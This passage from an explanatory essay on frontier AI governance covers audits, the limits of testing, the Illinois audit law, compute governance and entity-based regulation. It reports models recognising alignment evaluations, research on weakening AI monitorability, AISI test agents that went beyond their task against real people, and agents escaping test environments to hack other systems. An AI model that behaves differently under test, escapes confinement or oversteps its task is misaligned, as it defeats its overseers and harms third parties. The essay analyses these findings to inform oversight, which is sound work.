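When the paper appeared in January 2026, only level 1 was ready for use. The paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027, but only with large investments beforehand. Many of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing.

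The largest developers should be able to afford these audits even if the cost estimates are several times too low. A level 2 audit would cost about as much as one hour of Colossus 2, based on the earlier estimate of $25 million a day for that site.

A bigger problem is that audits go out of date. Companies keep changing their models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days. The paper recommends that a certificate lapse automatically after an important change, although experts don't yet agree on which changes count as important.

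### Why passing a test guarantees so little

Crash tests work because engineers have a theory that connects one crash with others. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometers an hour should also protect them in a similar crash at 30. Nobody has such a theory for neural networks, and Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators who want to test AI the same way have overlooked the need for one.

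In one thought experiment, a regulator tests a talking toy with a set of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and the safe ones don't. A toy that refuses every request containing that word would get a perfect score, but it might still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using the word. Real models have learned similar shortcuts, such as classifying every sports picture as tennis.

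Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in the future. They would require a human to oversee every AI decision in dangerous uses, and would put warning labels like those on cigarettes on AI for other uses.

One reply is that a sample can be informative even without a theory of causes. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and an auditor tests n requests chosen at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is

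(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about 5 percent. So an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.03 percent.

This is a good reply to the claim that the size of a benchmark makes no difference. But at a failure rate of 0.03 percent, a service that handled a billion requests a day would still give 300,000 bad answers daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, but criminals choose their requests deliberately and ordinary users keep finding new uses for a model. It also works only with fresh questions, because, as Stanovsky and colleagues warn, developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark end up fitting it to the benchmark's quirks. An auditor can therefore use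 random tests to estimate roughly how often ordinary users will encounter a fault, but not to establish whether a determined attacker can find one.

### When a model recognizes a test

Auditors who rely on tests also assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

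A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. But if it does behave differently, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all have the same bias.

Overseers can also check models in use, often by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent were indeed weakening, some faster than they had expected.

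### When work is cheaper to produce than to check

An auditor also needs time, and AI produces work much faster than people can examine it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of producing work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task is

H ÷ (K × (A + P))

where H measures how much information the task involves, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private knowledge. The cost of having a person check the result is

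w × t ÷ S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before a mistake comes to light and S is the checker's experience. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of production but doesn't change the cost of checking. The time t can vary enormously. Programmers learn within milliseconds if their code won't compile, while investors may wait years to find out whether they chose the right company.

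Suppose a report costs $100 to write and $20 to check. If AI reduces the cost of writing to $10, checking rises from a sixth of the total cost to two-thirds. A company can save most of the remaining cost by not checking, and some of the mistakes may harm other people. Hiring more experienced checkers may not solve the problem, because they also charge more. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to become scarcer, since people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

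The model is theoretical, and it assumes that checking depends on human time. Some of the best evidence against that assumption comes from software.

### What 180 million lines of proof leave out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing. It used to be so laborious that few projects could do it. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs.

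The total length given in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) averages nearly 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could read all of this, or needs to, because another program checks every step. In this case, the work became much easier both to produce and to check. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That is much less of a worry with a proof checker, which follows fixed rules and isn't a neural network.

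In Catalini and colleagues' model, an automatic check counts as production, and "verification" refers only to what people still have to judge. This definition makes their theory hard to refute, but people do still have to decide which property is worth proving and whether the assumptions match the computer that will run the program.

These proofs depend on several assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 test entry points, which are particular ways of running the libraries' code. They cover only inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, unlike many real programs.

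Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the programs' own built-in checks, but generally not wrong answers. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 didn't crash the servers, so proofs of this kind wouldn't have caught them.

A proof's guarantee also depends on the underlying software working correctly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running many test inputs through a data-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

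None of this provides a proof about a model's weights. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even a trivial property, such as starting every sentence with a capital letter whatever the prompt, is too hard for any known method to verify in general. Proofs could still help an auditor with the software around the model. For example, a developer might be able to prove that the program confining an AI agent never lets it open certain files.

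### Who pays auditors, and who has the computers?

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is unfavorable. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough to solve them. It therefore recommends developing other ways to pay for audits, and at level 3 it would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited.

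It also recommends that auditors avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, the warning threshold for fees from one client is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual total. A firm that audited only the five leading AI developers, and charged them equally, would get 20 percent from each. Because so many experts own shares in the developers, the paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

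A government can avoid the problem of fees by testing models itself. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading models independently and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards. But a public tester needs secure facilities. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

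Computing power is harder to obtain independently. Auditors need enough to run many tests at once and repeat them, which for a frontier model usually means using the developer's machines or rented ones. Repeating a training run to check the developer's account of it would cost roughly as much as the original, so auditors realistically have to rely on the developer's logs. A developer that supplies the computers might be able to watch the tests and prepare for the next audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that the developer can't observe or influence.

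### The Illinois audit requirement

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Each must have an annual audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

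The Illinois law, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit of "compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements. On this wording, a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader audit, in which auditors will examine the risks of models and the measures against them.

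Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that auditors must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can set security rules. Auditors and developers may well disagree about whether this includes a model's weights. An auditor can probably check compliance with most procedures without the weights, but may need them to check a claim about what the model can do.

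The Illinois law deals with some conflicts of interest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained when the bill passed that the developer still hires and pays the auditor. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to keep the developer as a client.

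The public will see only a high-level summary, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of one level 2 audit, so large developers will probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

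The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0, but Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, objected that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes a shortage of qualified auditors, but treats it as a reason to train more of them quickly. The law should help by guaranteeing future auditors some customers. If auditors are still scarce in 2028, the same small group may audit every leading developer, with no one equally qualified to check its work.

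## Should rules apply to the chips, the model or the company?

Auditors and inspectors can usually examine a frontier AI system only if a rule covers it. Lawmakers can tie that rule to the chips, to a property of the model or to the company that builds it. Complexity affects each option differently, because the chips are the easiest part of the system to observe and the model's weights are the hardest to understand.

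### The case for chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why this could work. Large data centers are easy to detect. Whoever holds the chips can prevent others from using them. Chips are easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure. Only a few companies can make them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone with a copy can make another.

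A frontier AI system may be hard to understand, but it is also hard to hide. An inspector can count the cooling units outside a building without knowing how the model inside works. The complexity of the supply chain even makes oversight easier, because only ASML can build the most advanced lithography machines, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make most of the world's best AI chips. A government with influence over those two companies can affect almost everyone's supply, as American export controls already do.

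### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that they estimate how much power the computers use and how many chips there are. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. At Fairwater, it first gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

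Images also let outsiders check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from that month shows that workers had not finished the foundations. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

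But nobody can tell from above what the computers are doing. Epoch AI often doesn't know which company uses a site, and it estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Even with a complete list of sites, officials would need the owners' records to find out which models were running there, and those records could expose customers' private information. A finished model is even harder to track because one copy needs relatively few chips, so rules about chips suit training much better than use.

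### Training in many small pieces

With newer training methods, the chips don't have to exchange results after every step. Small groups of them can each train their own copy of the model for many steps, then share the results over an ordinary internet connection. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training spread over several clusters from training on computers contributed by members of a community. Both can be harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer could divide a job among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold, much as criminals divide payments to avoid money-laundering checks. It warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

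Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how a developer might evade a proposed treaty that would make it register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. In the simulation, hardware split into groups too small to register costs $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

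Evasion is harder than these prices make it look. A small group of chips doesn't have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could do that normal run openly and stay well below California's legal threshold of 10²⁶. Scattering chips in such small groups therefore makes sense mainly for evading much stricter limits, such as the treaty's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ operations. Larger groups would waste less computation, but they are easier to find.

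Even a small group of chips leaves traces in its electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least about twice that much power, only six had similarly steady demand. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already used power monitoring to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 percent.

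A developer could avoid this kind of detection by putting the chips inside a factory or another business that already uses a lot of power. Grid data alone wouldn't reveal them, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits a year in the United States, roughly as many as the federal workplace-safety agency makes now. That is feasible but a lot of work, and the treaty that would require it is only a proposal.

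Volunteers and small companies that pool their computers are a more distant concern. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because such groups would struggle to gather enough hardware.

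Efficiency gains may weaken chip rules more than evasion does. As methods and hardware improve, developers can reach a given ability with fewer chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that some specialized models could be dangerous without needing many chips.

### The case for the model

The case for tying rules to the model is that much of the danger depends on what the model can do, whoever owns it. Such rules would cover a small company with a dangerous model but not a large company whose AI only sorts photographs. The most direct way to decide which models to cover would be to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

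*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives several reasons why it is difficult to base rules on a model's dangerous abilities. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A dangerous ability may appear during training, before anyone tests for it. Companies also have a good reason not to look for dangers if finding one would bring them under regulation.

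Lawmakers have therefore mostly used the amount of computing in a training run. Developers can estimate this before the run starts, and more computing has generally produced more capable models. But training compute is an increasingly poor measure of ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which performs better when it has more computing power while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, which is also below that level.

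A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for a few frontier models will apply to many ordinary ones unless someone keeps raising it. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days if training achieves 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, as Epoch AI assumes for another large site.

The total is also hard to define. When a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If one model writes training data for another, the computing behind that data might count too. A model that keeps learning while in service would have no final total. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers could choose whichever counting method kept them below the limit.

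### The case for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, which is called entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and they expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models do. Much of American banking and insurance law regulates companies this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

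Many of the risks they describe aren't properties of a single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models might be dangerous only when used together. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in the serving software, so a rule that applied only when a company released a new model would have missed them. Under a company rule, the developer could report regularly on everything it runs, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

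A company might try to escape a spending rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and this would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers. The rule would probably also catch the developer in Rahman's simulation who scattered $3.8 billion of hardware in unregistered groups, but it would miss the one who spent $31 million.

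The more serious objection is that a small company could also build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. If frontier models became able to help make biological weapons, open-weight models might be able to within months, and a rule for the biggest spenders wouldn't apply to the people who downloaded them. They suggest investing heavily in defenses for critical infrastructure, which seems sensible but wouldn't oversee AI developers.

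### How detailed should the rules be?

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, presented "The Dog and the Frisbee", a paper he wrote with the economist Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations, by running so that the frisbee stays at a roughly constant angle in its view. Haldane asked whether the complex banking rules of recent decades were a poor way to control crises (Bank of England, *The dog and the frisbee*, 2012). He answered that "you do not fight complexity with complexity" (quoted in NBR, *Regulators are fighting fires with fire*, 2012).

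One of his reasons was that complex rules require information that takes a lot of work to collect. A regulator can base a bank's minimum capital on the risk of each asset, which takes many estimates, or set it as a share of the bank's total assets. The simple rule takes less work to apply, and a bad estimate of risk can't distort it.

But simple rules are easy to game. A bank that needs the same capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations, or spend $990 million a year. Complex rules don't necessarily solve this, because lawyers can exploit every extra definition, as the disputes over counting operations show. Evasion of a simple rule is at least easier to notice.

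Haldane's argument for simple rules probably applies even more strongly to AI, because bank regulators have long records of failures they can use to calibrate a detailed formula, and AI regulators have almost none. But the argument applies better to which companies a law should cover than to what inspectors should do. The Webb telescope's review board, for example, had a simple assignment but still looked into solvents, wiring and loose nuts. A good AI law could combine a short, clear test for which companies it covers with broad powers to investigate and a general ban on arrangements meant to avoid the law.

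### Can regulation contain AI at all?

In *Governing Hyperobjects*, Potts (2025) argues that no conventional regulation, however well designed, can contain AI. The philosopher Timothy Morton uses the word "hyperobject" for things, such as global warming, that are spread so widely through time and space that nobody can ever see the whole. Potts puts AI in this class, along with the internet and nuclear waste.

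In standard regulatory economics, a government identifies a market failure, such as pollution that harms people who didn't cause it, and corrects it with a tax, a liability rule or a ban. Potts compares this to a control system, in which a regulator stands outside the system, measures the result and adjusts. The regulator also needs a usable model of the system. Potts thinks that neither is possible with AI because it is everywhere and keeps changing. Potts therefore calls attempts to control AI in this way "doomed to failure" and proposes rules built into software, which people and machines would develop together.

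Potts concedes that any particular AI system in use is easy to locate, contain and regulate. The best reply starts from this concession, because laws apply to particular systems and companies, not to AI as a whole. Governments regulate nuclear waste in the same way, one site at a time. Potts's own example of a control system is a central bank that adjusts interest rates to control inflation. A central bank is part of the economy it tries to manage and has only a rough model of that economy, but it can still influence prices.

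The argument is still partly right, because laws that made each AI developer careful might do little about the combined effect of many AI systems on jobs or politics. Similarly, a country can regulate every power station and still fail to stop global warming.

### What current laws let officials see

Three of the main laws on frontier AI mix these approaches. In the table, the computing thresholds come from Rahman. The state duties come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the EU's powers from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

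| Law | What triggers it | What officials can see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Being a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Registrations, published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
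| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Providing a general-purpose model, with safety testing required above 10²⁵ operations | The model itself, which the European Commission can evaluate | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is a hybrid in Ball and Ramakrishnan's terms, because a model triggers it but the duties fall on the company. They consider hybrids a sensible intermediate step. Under both state laws, officials mostly see what the developer chooses to write. But California also protects whistleblowers, who can report what a safety framework leaves out. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

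The Commission has much stronger powers, since it can examine a model and restrict its sale, but those powers may not cover everything a developer does. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is meant to cover this kind of internal activity.

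None of these laws tracks chips, so officials have no register of clusters to check against what a developer reports about its training runs. If Colossus 2 can pass 10²⁶ operations in under two days, a satellite image of the site can show that its owner could have crossed the California threshold, but not whether it did. Officials would need the developer's own records of its computer use to find out.
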